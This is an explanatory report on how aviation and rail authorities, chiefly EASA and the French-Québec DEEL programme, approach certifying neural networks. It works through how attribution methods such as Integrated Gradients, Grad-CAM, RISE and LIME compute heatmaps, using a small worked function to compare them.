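# Evaluating attribution and explainability methods for industrial certification

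## Aircraft certification, neural networks and the French research programme on explanations

Explainability methods are meant to show why a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, gave a particular output. For an image, the result is usually a coloured overlay that is brightest over the regions that counted most towards the output. Since 2018 a group of laboratories and manufacturers centred on Toulouse, the home of Airbus, has developed such methods and ways of measuring how good they are. Its industrial members want to put neural networks into aircraft and trains, but an authority must first certify the equipment on the basis of documented evidence. It is not yet settled whether an explanation can be part of that evidence. The answer depends on what an explanation would have to be for a certifier to rely on it.

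### How an authority certifies aircraft software

Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, defines certification as the evaluation of an argument that a system, with its architecture, settings and safeguards, complies with the regulations. The manufacturer applying for approval (the applicant) must convince an authority, which is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Applicants mostly follow an industry standard that the authority already recognises as a means of compliance, an accepted method for showing that a product meets a requirement. For software on board aircraft, the standard is DO-178C, which came into use in January 2012.

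*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps that come well before anyone writes code. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out what would follow if each one failed, and grade each failure on a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic. The worse the failure, the higher the function's assurance level, from E up to A, and the more the applicant has to do. On a large transport aircraft, the loss of a function such as flight control would be catastrophic, so the function may not fail more than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), and no single failure may cause its loss.

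Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware because they can measure how often components break. Conventional software does not wear out. It either contains a mistake or does not, so the standards focus on how people write and check it. According to Delseny and colleagues, the principle is that stricter rules make engineers less likely to introduce faults. DO-178C applies this principle through a list of objectives that grows with the assurance level.

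Level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, has no objectives. Level D (minor effects) has 26, level C (major effects) has 62, level B (hazardous) has 69 and level A (catastrophic) has 71. The biggest change between C and A is in the number of objectives that the applicant must meet "with independence", which means that the person who verifies a requirement or a piece of code cannot be its author. Level D has 2 of these, level C has 5, level B has 18 and level A has 30.

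Many of the objectives concern traceability. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, lists four layers that the applicant must link at level A: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. Every system requirement must be traceable to code and test cases, and all code must be traceable to a requirement. Suppose the system must warn the crew when the aircraft drifts too far from the runway's centreline. A low-level requirement gives the formula for the drift and the threshold, a dozen lines of code compute it, and the tests use positions on both sides of the threshold. Code that traces to no requirement counts as an audit finding against the applicant even if it works. Applicants also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised, to find parts that no test has reached.

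Railway certification is similar. An independent assessor reviews the safety case, and a long-standing French principle, *globalement au moins équivalent*, allows a new system if it adds no risk compared with a similar one already in service. According to Delseny and colleagues, the European standard for railway software recognises artificial intelligence only at its lowest safety level, for tasks such as predicting defects, and does not recommend it at higher levels.

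### What changes when the software is a neural network

Take a camera in the nose of an airliner on final approach. It produces an image with the runway as a pale, tapering strip in the lower half, approach lights in front of it, grass on both sides, a town behind and sky above. A neural network takes in the image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a runway. (A working system would also return the runway's position, but one number is enough to explain the terms.)

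The computer stores the image as a list of numbers, *x*, which record the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The network processes these numbers in a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative sum with zero. The first layer computes max(0, *Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a table of weights and *b* a list of constants, and the second layer takes the result as its input. The last layer produces the score.

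Engineers set the weights by training the network on a collection of images labelled with the right answers. A training program compares the network's output with the right answer, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. The Toulouse group has published one such collection, LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). It holds over 17,000 synthetic images of runways and more than 1,800 annotated pictures from real landings, according to *DEEL project*, a web page of IRT Saint Exupéry, the research institute that manages much of the French work. In the systems that regulators are considering first, training ends before the equipment enters service, and the aircraft carries a fixed network, often with millions of weights.

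Traceability fails for a neural network because its individual weights can't be linked to specific requirements. No engineer can state what the aircraft would lose without a given weight, and a requirement that the system shall detect a runway in haze traces to all the weights at once. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer count this among the main obstacles to approval. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. They point out that structural coverage fails too, because every input exercises all the units of the network to some degree. A single test image can yield 100% coverage, so the figure doesn't measure how thorough the testing was.

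The upper end of the chain is also weak, because engineers tend to use machine learning for tasks that are hard to specify. Nobody can describe a runway's appearance, from every angle and in every kind of weather, precisely enough to code from. Delseny and colleagues suggest that the training data could serve as detailed requirements. That would keep the chain intact on paper, but an auditor cannot tell from a labelled photograph which of its features should matter.

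Zietsman attributes the breakdown to non-determinism, meaning that the same input may produce different outputs. This describes chatbots, which pick their words partly at random, better than it describes a runway detector with fixed weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of learned systems as "neither random nor unpredictable". Engineers can run the same image again and expect the same score, but they still have no explanation of the score that they could check against a requirement.

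Some networks are easier to check because engineers already have the correct answers. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally used lookup tables of about 2 gigabytes, which researchers have replaced with networks of about 3 megabytes. Engineers can compare the networks' outputs with the tables. Pagetti calls this the simplest situation for working out a certification strategy. Engineers can't check a network that processes nose camera images this way, because no table of correct answers exists for all the images the camera could take.

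Authorities have so far kept most of the old process and added to it. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes a development cycle with extra steps for managing data, training the model and verifying both. EASA calls this extra work learning assurance, meaning the planned activities by which an applicant shows that a trained model meets its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that even with learning assurance, EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. An early American test case, a Collins network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, is at level D.

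How to carry out learning assurance is still partly unresolved. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. It also identifies the difficulty of tracing a path from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a learned component has to work, to the network itself.

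### Explaining one image of a runway

Suppose the network gives the approach image a score of 0.96. An attribution method scores each part of the input for its importance to that one output. In a simple version, a program paints a grey square over part of the tarmac and runs the network again. If the output falls to 0.51, the square gets an importance of 0.45. A grey square over the sky might lower the output only to 0.95, which gives an importance of 0.01. After trying every square, the program colours each one by its importance and lays the colours over the photograph to make a heatmap, also known as a saliency map. The grey is the baseline, the value that replaces a part of the input that the method treats as removed. This is a post hoc explanation because engineers compute it after training, for a model that was not designed to be readable.

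A concept-based explanation lists features that researchers have found inside the network, whereas a heatmap highlights pixels. For the same image, the list might attribute most of the score to "runway edge" and a smaller part to "approach lights". An engineer could compare this list with a requirement more easily than they could compare a patch of red pixels, provided the names match what the network has learned.

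Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Suppose nearly all the runways in the training images had approach lights, and the network's score depends on those lights. A faithful heatmap would be bright over the lights, and an engineer who saw it would know to worry about airfields without them. An unfaithful heatmap might be bright over the tarmac, where people expect it to be, so the engineer would probably find it more convincing. The engineer could not detect the error by studying the heatmap more closely, because they have no independent knowledge of what the network computes to compare it with.

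Certification evidence is material that an applicant submits to show that a system meets a requirement. Zietsman's main subject is the documents that govern AI systems, but the paper includes a useful summary of what evidence has to do under DO-178C:

- support the particular objective for which the applicant cites it;
- survive review by someone who did not produce it;
- agree with the project's other records;
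- come from a process as rigorous and independent as the assurance level demands.

A heatmap of the runway image is not obviously sufficient evidence for certification. It concerns one image, while the requirement covers every approach within the ODD. A reviewer who recomputes it with a black baseline may get a different result, and would then need a way to tell which to believe. Engineers can use heatmaps to look for faults during development without submitting them, and each heatmap then matters much less. A certifier who gives an applicant credit for a heatmap needs grounds for thinking that it is faithful and that it bears on a stated requirement.

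### The DEEL programme

Much of the French work on these problems comes from DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a research programme that institutions in France and Québec run together. IRT Saint Exupéry, a technology research institute in Toulouse with industrial and academic members, dates the idea to September 2017. CRIAQ, Québec's aerospace research consortium, and IVADO, a data institute in Montréal, joined under a March 2018 agreement. Work started in France in September 2018 and in Québec in May 2019.

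In April 2019 the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI) became one of four interdisciplinary AI institutes under a French government scheme, and DEEL became part of it. ANITI now has more than 300 researchers, 19 research chairs and over 60 partners. In Québec, CRIAQ leads DEEL together with the Institute Intelligence and Data (IID) of Université Laval, as ANITI (2022) reported when the partners reached a new collaboration agreement.

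The companies' interest was practical. François Laviolette, the scientific head of DEEL in Québec, told Université Laval's news service, ULaval Nouvelles, that the inability to explain and certify AI systems limits their use, especially in critical systems such as those on aircraft. IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEpendable & Explainable Learning* (2021) states that the programme aims to provide tools that let industrial partners "secure and certify" the development of critical systems containing AI "in a short time".

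Université de Toulouse named Airbus, Thales, Continental and Renault among DEEL's early partners. The programme's certification workgroup, which began in April 2019, also included engineers from the engine maker Safran and the French national railway, SNCF. The workgroup produced the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, which lists explainability as one of seven main challenges in certifying learned components.

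SNCF's equivalent of the runway image is the lineside signal. A driverless train on an existing line has to obey the same signals as a human driver, so a camera and a network have to read them. According to Pagetti's presentation of the workgroup's rail study, one type of French signal panel can show up to 18 different states, and a ten-car passenger train moving at 100 km/h needs about 500 metres to stop. The network therefore has to recognise the signal from far off, and it has to do so in any weather.

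DEEL's first phase ran from 2018 to 2023 with a budget of €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry. IRT Saint Exupéry credits it with over 80 publications, more than 100 deliveries to industrial partners and eight software libraries, including Xplique, a toolkit of explanation methods. Six of the libraries are open source. IID's *DEEL* reports that the first phase in Québec lasted until December 2025, with $6.7 million, more than 67 publications, 24 doctorates and four industrial partners: Thales, CAE, Bombardier and Bell. Both sets of figures come from the organisers, measure research output and include no certified component.

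The French and Québec sides are both now in a second phase. The French phase began in January 2024 and is due to last four years. It covers explainability, bias in data, guarantees and measures of uncertainty, robustness, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and fitting networks onto embedded hardware. It also extends the earlier work from images to text and to combinations of the two. The Québec phase runs from 2026 to 2031 and covers robustness, interpretability, reliability and agency.

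The move to text has already produced Interpreto, a library that IRT Saint Exupéry launched in January 2026. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2026) presented it at a computational linguistics conference in July. It offers attribution methods and concept-based explanations for language models, along with metrics for judging the results. IRT Saint Exupéry lists Thales, Renault and Ampère, Renault's electric-car company, among the industrial partners in the library's development.

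## What certification guidance asks explanations to show

EASA sets out what it expects from explanations in its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. It published the current version, Issue 2, in March 2024. The paper consists of numbered objectives for applicants. Some have an "anticipated" means of compliance, which EASA expects to accept but has not yet adopted. EASA describes the paper as a usable first set of objectives, not as definitive or detailed guidance. The paper can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to it in the documents it uses to settle particular issues with an applicant.

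The Concept Paper defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a machine-learned application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. An explanation is the information itself. "Reliable" is the quality closest to fidelity. A heatmap that misrepresents what the runway network computes could be easy to understand, relevant to the pilot's task and on time, but still unreliable. EASA's objectives cover reliability in much less detail than the other qualities.

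### Two kinds of reader

EASA divides explainability according to who needs it. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. They want to establish causal relationships between a model's inputs and outputs, find where it performs badly, reveal bias in the model or its data, and work out what happened in an accident. Operational explainability is for the people who use the system, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. They need to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has just done.

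Explainability was a separate part of EASA's first AI roadmap in 2020. In Issue 2, the agency split it in two, placing development explainability alongside learning assurance and moving operational explainability into its guidance on human factors.

The French DEEL workgroup also starts from the reader. EASA cites its 2021 white paper, by Delseny and colleagues, for analysing the need for explainability by category of user. Cima and colleagues, whose study for EASA and Daedalean followed a joint project in 2020, describe the white paper's findings as compatible with that project's. If an explanation's adequacy depends on who reads it, a single quality score is unlikely to be enough. A certifier may need to know that a heatmap matches the network's computation, while a pilot may need to understand an explanation within two seconds.

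EASA expects to require development explainability regardless of how autonomous the system is. The depth required depends mainly on how serious a failure would be, whereas for operational explainability, the requirements depend on how much authority the system has.

### What engineers and certifiers should get from an explanation

Under objective EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than the end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, the applicant works out what each of them needs. EASA's anticipated means of compliance for EXP-02 gives three goals that the explanations should at least support:

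- strengthening the input-output link;
- detecting residual bias in the trained model, the inference model (the version that runs in operation) or both;
- absence of unintended behaviours.

EASA does not say what a stronger input-output link would be. For the runway detector, it could reasonably mean that engineers should be able to show that the score depends on the runway and not on something that usually appears with it. Showing this would restore a little of the lost traceability. Attribution methods are at least relevant here, since they assign the output to parts of the input.

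A network's reliance on approach lights would be a residual bias, and heatmaps over a varied set of test images might expose it. The mention of the inference model matters because engineers usually have to convert a trained network to run on aircraft hardware, and a heatmap made on a workstation describes the network before conversion. Cima and colleagues treat it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after conversion. An applicant who relied on heatmaps would presumably have to show that the heatmaps also hold for the converted network.

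The most demanding goal is to show that a model has no unintended behaviours. In conventional software, traceability and structural coverage help to find code that isn't linked to any requirement. A heatmap could reveal an unintended behaviour, but no number of ordinary-looking heatmaps would establish that there are none. Explanations of the model as a whole fit this goal better, provided they include everything that affects the output.

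EXP-03 concerns the methods. The applicant has to identify and document methods that satisfy the needs found under EXP-02, and they may work at item level, output level or both. An item-level explanation describes the trained model as a whole, and an output-level explanation describes one of its results. (EASA calls only the output-level kind "post hoc", a narrower use of the phrase than is common among researchers.) As item-level methods for image networks, EASA mentions:

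- filter visualisations, which show the patterns that the network's small image filters respond to;
- generative methods, which create artificial images to show what the network has learned;
- maximally activating inputs, the images that produce the strongest response in a chosen part of the network.

For single outputs, EASA's guidance mentions saliency maps (heatmaps), visualisations of the network's internal activations, and local approximation, in which a simpler model imitates the network near one input. These are examples, and EASA notes that the list mostly suits computer vision and will change with research. An applicant who uses a listed method still has to argue that it meets the stated need, and EASA does not prescribe how.

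### Where the list of methods came from

EASA took these examples from CoDANN II, a study by Cima and colleagues that ran from July 2020 to May 2021. The team found that different authors and fields use "explainability" and "interpretability" in many ways, some of them conflicting. It planned to survey the available techniques and then identify the gaps in learning assurance, "if any", that they could fill, which leaves open the possibility that explanations add nothing to an assurance case.

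Cima and colleagues sort the methods by whether they explain the whole system or one output, and consider what they contribute to learning assurance and human-machine interaction. Their main example is a network that detects other aircraft in camera images, whereas the first joint project dealt with landing guidance. Daedalean chose traffic detection partly because it is as complex as the products that manufacturers are likely to submit.

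The study and the first edition of the Concept Paper were developed in parallel, and each drew on the other. On its page about Cima and colleagues' report, EASA confirms that it used findings from both joint projects when it drafted its first guidance in 2021. But EASA and Daedalean state in the report that nothing in it should create expectations about future certification. The guidance is also non-binding, so the saliency maps it borrows from the study as examples have weak standing.

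### Monitoring and recording

The remaining development objectives have less to do with explanation in the usual sense. EASA wants the applicant to design the system so that it can:

- indicate how confident it is in its output (EXP-04);
- check that its inputs are within the ODD (EXP-05);
- check that its outputs are within the specified performance limits (EXP-06);
- check that its confidence is within the specified limits (EXP-07).

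Under EXP-08, the applicant must also arrange to record the results of these checks. EXP-09 covers the recording of operational data in general. The recorded data should be enough to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the user.

A runway detector could meet all six without a heatmap. It would need a confidence figure, an alarm for images unlike those in the ODD, limits on its outputs and a recorder. Engineers can also test most of these features against known facts. For example, if the detector reports 90% confidence on each of a thousand labelled images, about nine hundred of its answers should be right. Heatmaps have no comparable set of right answers to test against.

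The recording objective may help investigators explain a system's outputs after an accident. EASA expects recording to start automatically, no later than the system itself, and to preserve the order of inputs and outputs. For use after an accident, an airborne system needs a crashworthy memory, and investigators need the tools to read it. If they have the stored image and an exact copy of the network, they can compute heatmaps on the ground with as many methods and baselines as they like, even if the pilots never saw one.

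### Why learning assurance comes first

EASA treats learning assurance as the source of confidence in a model's performance and intended behaviour, and adds: "Without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical." An explanation of a badly trained network would describe behaviour that nobody should approve.

Cima and colleagues present the work that has to come first as a W-shaped process, a modification of the V-shaped cycle that engineers use for conventional systems. Engineers derive data requirements from the system's requirements, then collect and label the data. They choose metrics and candidate designs before training. After training, they evaluate a single model on test data not used in its training and pass the failure cases to the safety assessment. They then convert the model for the aircraft's hardware and verify it again in that form. A check independent of the earlier work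 confirms that they used the data correctly throughout.

EASA concedes that even this process may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough. It expects explainability methods to help with learning assurance, but it also treats learning assurance as a precondition for explainability. These positions are compatible if engineers use a heatmap to find a fault, retrain the network and then rely on the new test results. The reasoning would be circular if an applicant used heatmaps to prove that training had gone well and cited the quality of the training as the reason to trust the heatmaps.

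EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to explain the "black box" well enough to meet every objective, and its guidance on safety risk mitigation covers the remaining risk. An applicant might, for example, limit what the network is allowed to do. In addition to its general exclusion of levels A and B, EASA will at first accept only level D for unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels.

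### Explanations for pilots and controllers

For operational explanations, EASA proposes five attributes that would make the idea measurable or at least open to practical assessment:

- understandability: the explanation is clear and unambiguous (EXP-11);
- relevance: the user can judge from it whether a decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12);
- level of abstraction: the amount of detail suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise (EXP-13 and EXP-14);
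- timeliness: it arrives when the user needs it, or on request (EXP-15 and EXP-16);
- validity: the applicant ensures that the explanation is valid (EXP-17).

The applicant first decides, for each relevant output, how much explanation the user needs (EXP-10). This depends largely on EASA's AI levels, which describe how people and the system share authority. These levels are separate from the software assurance levels A to E.

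| AI level | One of EASA's examples | Explanation the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | A display that improves the detection of other aircraft | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B, assistance | An assistant that suggests where to divert | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A, cooperation | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for approach | Enough to work with the system, including feedback on its actions |
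| 2B, collaboration | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and work towards a shared goal |
| 3A, supervised automation | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override the system when necessary |
| 3B, full automation | A flight with no human user | None |

A runway detector that only outlined the runway on a cockpit display would probably be level 1A, so its pilots would need no new kind of explanation, though its developers and certifiers still would. At level 3B, the only readers of explanations are developers, certifiers and investigators.

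Even when pilots need an explanation, a heatmap would often be the wrong form. EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might include the system's goal, the context and assumptions of its training, the weight it gave to each factor, any trade-off it made, and the sources of its data. A heatmap shows little more than the weights for one image. Timing also matters. For example, the crew should know before a system lowers the landing gear, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical emergency, however, EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations.

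EASA treats explanations as one of several influences on trust, alongside the user's experience and the system's record, and points out that an explanation that reports a malfunction will not increase trust in the system. It also observes that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations. This makes validity more important, because users who examine explanations less closely are less likely to notice errors in them. The last two objectives, EXP-18 and EXP-19, cover training in how to respond when the system leaves its ODD or loses confidence, and timely information about unsafe conditions.

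### From the Concept Paper to regulation

EASA intended Issue 2 as a basis for formal rules, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has given it a legal reason to write them. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The public had three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

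The proposal keeps explainability, which Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists as a key element alongside technical robustness, safety risk mitigation and human oversight. EASA told Halldale that the proposal classifies systems by their level of authority and also uses safety impact to adjust the requirements. Both criteria come from Issue 2. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, mark material on people's interaction with AI for transfer from the ethics objectives to the explainability objectives.

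NPA 2025-07 is generic and applies across aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to link it to the existing rules for each domain, including those under which EASA certifies aircraft. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements. EASA's list of recent AI work from the same month includes the first proposal but not the second.

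EASA (2026) has continued to develop the Concept Paper alongside the rules, releasing Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 for comment until 12 August. This issue extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and to other techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It is the last Concept Paper planned under the current roadmap.

EASA most recently summarised its position in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information that people need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". The definition in Issue 2 was about how the system produces its results. An applicant could satisfy much of the newer wording with good documentation and no heatmaps. The newer description is short and written for foreign regulators,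 so it may not signal a change of policy.

The same paper suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. Those about explanations come under the human role, with alerts, override and training. The questions on AI assurance cover data, performance, generalisation and robustness. EASA also writes that a tool may need qualification if people rely on its output in safety-related work without checking it independently. This could apply to software that generates explanations.

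Other authorities have taken up parts of this framework. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* cites explainability as one of EASA's building blocks, on the grounds that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

### The industry standard

ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States, will be the machine-learning equivalent of DO-178C. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International has worked on these questions since 2019. Its members come from industry, authorities and universities. Airbus and Thales, both early partners in DEEL, co-chair the European working group.

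*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which covers certifying hardware for neural networks, reports that EASA is expected to recognise the standard as a means of compliance. The standard adopts the W-shaped cycle and reuses as much of the existing software and hardware guidance as possible, so, like DO-178C, it will mainly govern how people develop and check a system.

Publication of ARP6983 / ED-324 has been delayed. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft, with the working group's next meeting on 7 December. The supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027, so if both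 dates hold, applicants will have the standard for about six months before they have the examples.

The title has also changed, from a "process standard" for products "implementing AI" in the consultation draft to "considerations" for systems and equipment implemented with machine learning. The new title sounds narrower and less prescriptive.

### Whether any text sets a pass mark

None of the nineteen explainability objectives in Issue 2 sets a minimum score for the quality of an explanation, names a metric for it, or states how many explanations an applicant should check. The closest is EXP-17, which says the applicant "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation". Validity is the only one of EASA's five attributes without an anticipated means of compliance. EXP-17 is an operational objective, and the development objectives have no equivalent, although engineers and certifiers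 are most likely to base a technical judgement on a heatmap.

EASA is more definite about surrogate models, which are learned models that manufacturers sometimes use in place of a slow physics simulation. Objectives SU-01 and SU-02 require the applicant to record the accuracy and fidelity of the original simulation, and to identify and mitigate the uncertainty that the surrogate adds. The surrogate should be as accurate as the simulation is credible, or the applicant must compensate for the difference. Engineers can measure that difference by running the surrogate and the simulation on the same inputs and subtracting one result from the other. A heatmap is also a simplified account of a more complicated model, but it is a different kind of thing from the network's output, so engineers have to decide what a correct heatmap would be before they can measure its error.

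None of the later documents has put a threshold into force. NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 are proposals, ED-324 is a draft, and the criterion in EASA's September paper is that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". EASA expects research to produce best practices that it can turn into further objectives or means of compliance. For now, an applicant who wants credit for a heatmap has to propose how to measure its validity and what score is good enough, then persuade the certifier to accept both.

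## How attribution methods compute a heatmap and what Xplique provides

An applicant who offers a heatmap as evidence has to say what its numbers measure before anyone can judge whether they are valid. Attribution methods differ on this. Two methods can both work exactly as designed on the same network and image and still produce different heatmaps, so a disagreement between them doesn't prove that either has gone wrong. A function small enough to work out by hand makes the differences visible:

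*f*(*x*) = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂*x*₃

The function takes four inputs, but its output does not depend on the fourth. Suppose each input represents a region of the runway image, with 1 for visible and 0 for blacked out. *x*₁ could be the tarmac, *x*₂ and *x*₃ the painted lines along its left and right sides, and *x*₄ the sky. The lines add to the output only when both are visible. The output is 3 when everything is visible and 0 when everything is black (the baseline). Most people would credit the tarmac with 2 and the sky with 0, but it is less obvious how to divide the remaining 1 between the lines.

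### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient for an input, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the small function, the four gradients are 2, *x*₃, *x*₂ and 0, so at (1, 1, 1, 1) the scores are (2, 1, 1, 0). Neural network training software already computes similar gradients by working backwards through the layers, so one forward and one backward pass give a score for every pixel. The saliency method colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) counts it among the first attribution methods for deep networks.

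These scores add up to 4, although the output is only 3, because the gradient counts the joint term once for each line. Flat stretches in the function are a more serious problem. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets a score of zero even though it alone determines the output. Gradients often vanish like this when a model's score is near its maximum, as a good runway detector's scores should be.

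Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

In the small function, all four inputs equal *α* along the path. The gradient for the left line is *x*₃, which equals *α*, so it averages 0.5 as *α* goes from 0 to 1. The tarmac's gradient is always 2. The scores are therefore (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which add up to 3. The scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. On a real network, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

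The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline for *x*₃ were 1 instead of 0, the left line would score 1 and the right line 0, even though the function and the image are the same. The factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) also means that any pixel matching the baseline scores zero. With the usual black baseline, every black pixel in a photograph of a night approach scores zero, regardless of how the network uses it.

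Sundararajan and colleagues defend Integrated Gradients with axioms, such as the requirement that two inputs that play identical roles get identical scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four other sets of axioms that do uniquely identify the method. These proofs show that the method divides credit by consistent rules, but they don't establish whether those rules are the ones an engineer checking a requirement wants.

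Gradients of image networks also tend to look noisy. SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the image with random noise added, and VarGrad takes their variance over the same copies. In the small function, the tarmac's gradient is 2 whatever the noise, so its variance is zero and VarGrad gives the tarmac the same score as the sky. An engineer who read that heatmap as showing importance would wrongly conclude that the tarmac didn't matter.

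### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The record for one filter is a feature map. In the last convolutional layers, filters tend to respond to parts of objects, and Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build a heatmap from those responses:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps *A*¹, *A*², … of the last convolutional layer.
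2. Weight each map by the average gradient of the chosen output *y* over the map's *Z* positions: *α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏ.
3. Add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero: *L* = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ᵏ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Suppose one filter responds to long straight edges and has a weight of 0.8, and another responds to grass and has a weight of −0.3. At the runway's edge, the first filter's map might have a value of 5 and the second's a value of 0, so the weighted sum is 4. In the middle of a field, the values might be 0 and 4, so the sum is −1.2, which step 3 changes to 0.

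Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It works only on convolutional networks, so the small function, which has no feature maps, has no Grad-CAM scores. The heatmap is coarse. In ResNet50, a common image network, the last feature maps are 7 × 7, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide, and a distant runway could fit into one cell. The smooth outline in the final heatmap comes from the enlargement in step 4.

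### Hiding parts of the image

The remaining methods need only the network's outputs. They change the image, run the network again and compare. Occlusion, the grey-square procedure described earlier, hides one region at a time and records the drop:

scoreᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with region *i* set to the baseline)

Hiding the tarmac lowers the function's output by 2, hiding either line lowers it by 1, and hiding the sky leaves it unchanged, so the scores are (2, 1, 1, 0). They match the gradient's scores only because this small function is linear in each input separately. On a real network, the two sets of scores would usually differ.

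Occlusion can miss regions that work together or stand in for each other. If either painted line were enough to identify the runway, hiding them in turn would change nothing and both would score zero. RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides many regions at once. A program draws a random 7 × 7 grid with about half its cells switched off, enlarges it with soft edges, shifts it by a random distance and multiplies the image by it. After thousands of such masks *M*, the score of a pixel *λ* is the average output over the masks that left it visible:

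*S*(*λ*) = E[ *f*(image × *M*) | *M*(*λ*) = 1 ]

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that this reading is exact only if one ignores the soft edges, which leave some pixels half visible. If each region of the small function is visible half the time, the scores are (2.25, 1.5, 1.5, 1.25). The sky gets 1.25 because that is the average output over all the masks, whether or not the sky is visible. Only the differences between RISE scores are informative, so the sky's 1.25 does not measure its contribution.

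Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for ResNet50, and they show cases where sampling still left background noise.

LIME fits a simple formula to the results. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a program divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys out random subsets of them. It then looks for the weights *w* that minimise

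Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *w*·*z*)²

where *z* records which superpixels are visible and *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²) gives more weight to versions at a small distance *D* from the original. (The full method also limits how many superpixels can have a weight.) For the small function, a fit that treats all sixteen combinations equally, and allows a constant term, gives (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0). As *σ* shrinks and the fit concentrates on nearly complete images, the scores for the lines rise towards 1. One setting therefore moves LIME from the Integrated Gradients answer to the occlusion answer.

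Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding superpixels cannot explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint. Haze would cause the same problem for a runway detector, since it also covers the whole image. The researchers also suggest measuring how well the linear formula fits the samples and reporting the result to the user, which would at least reveal a poor approximation.

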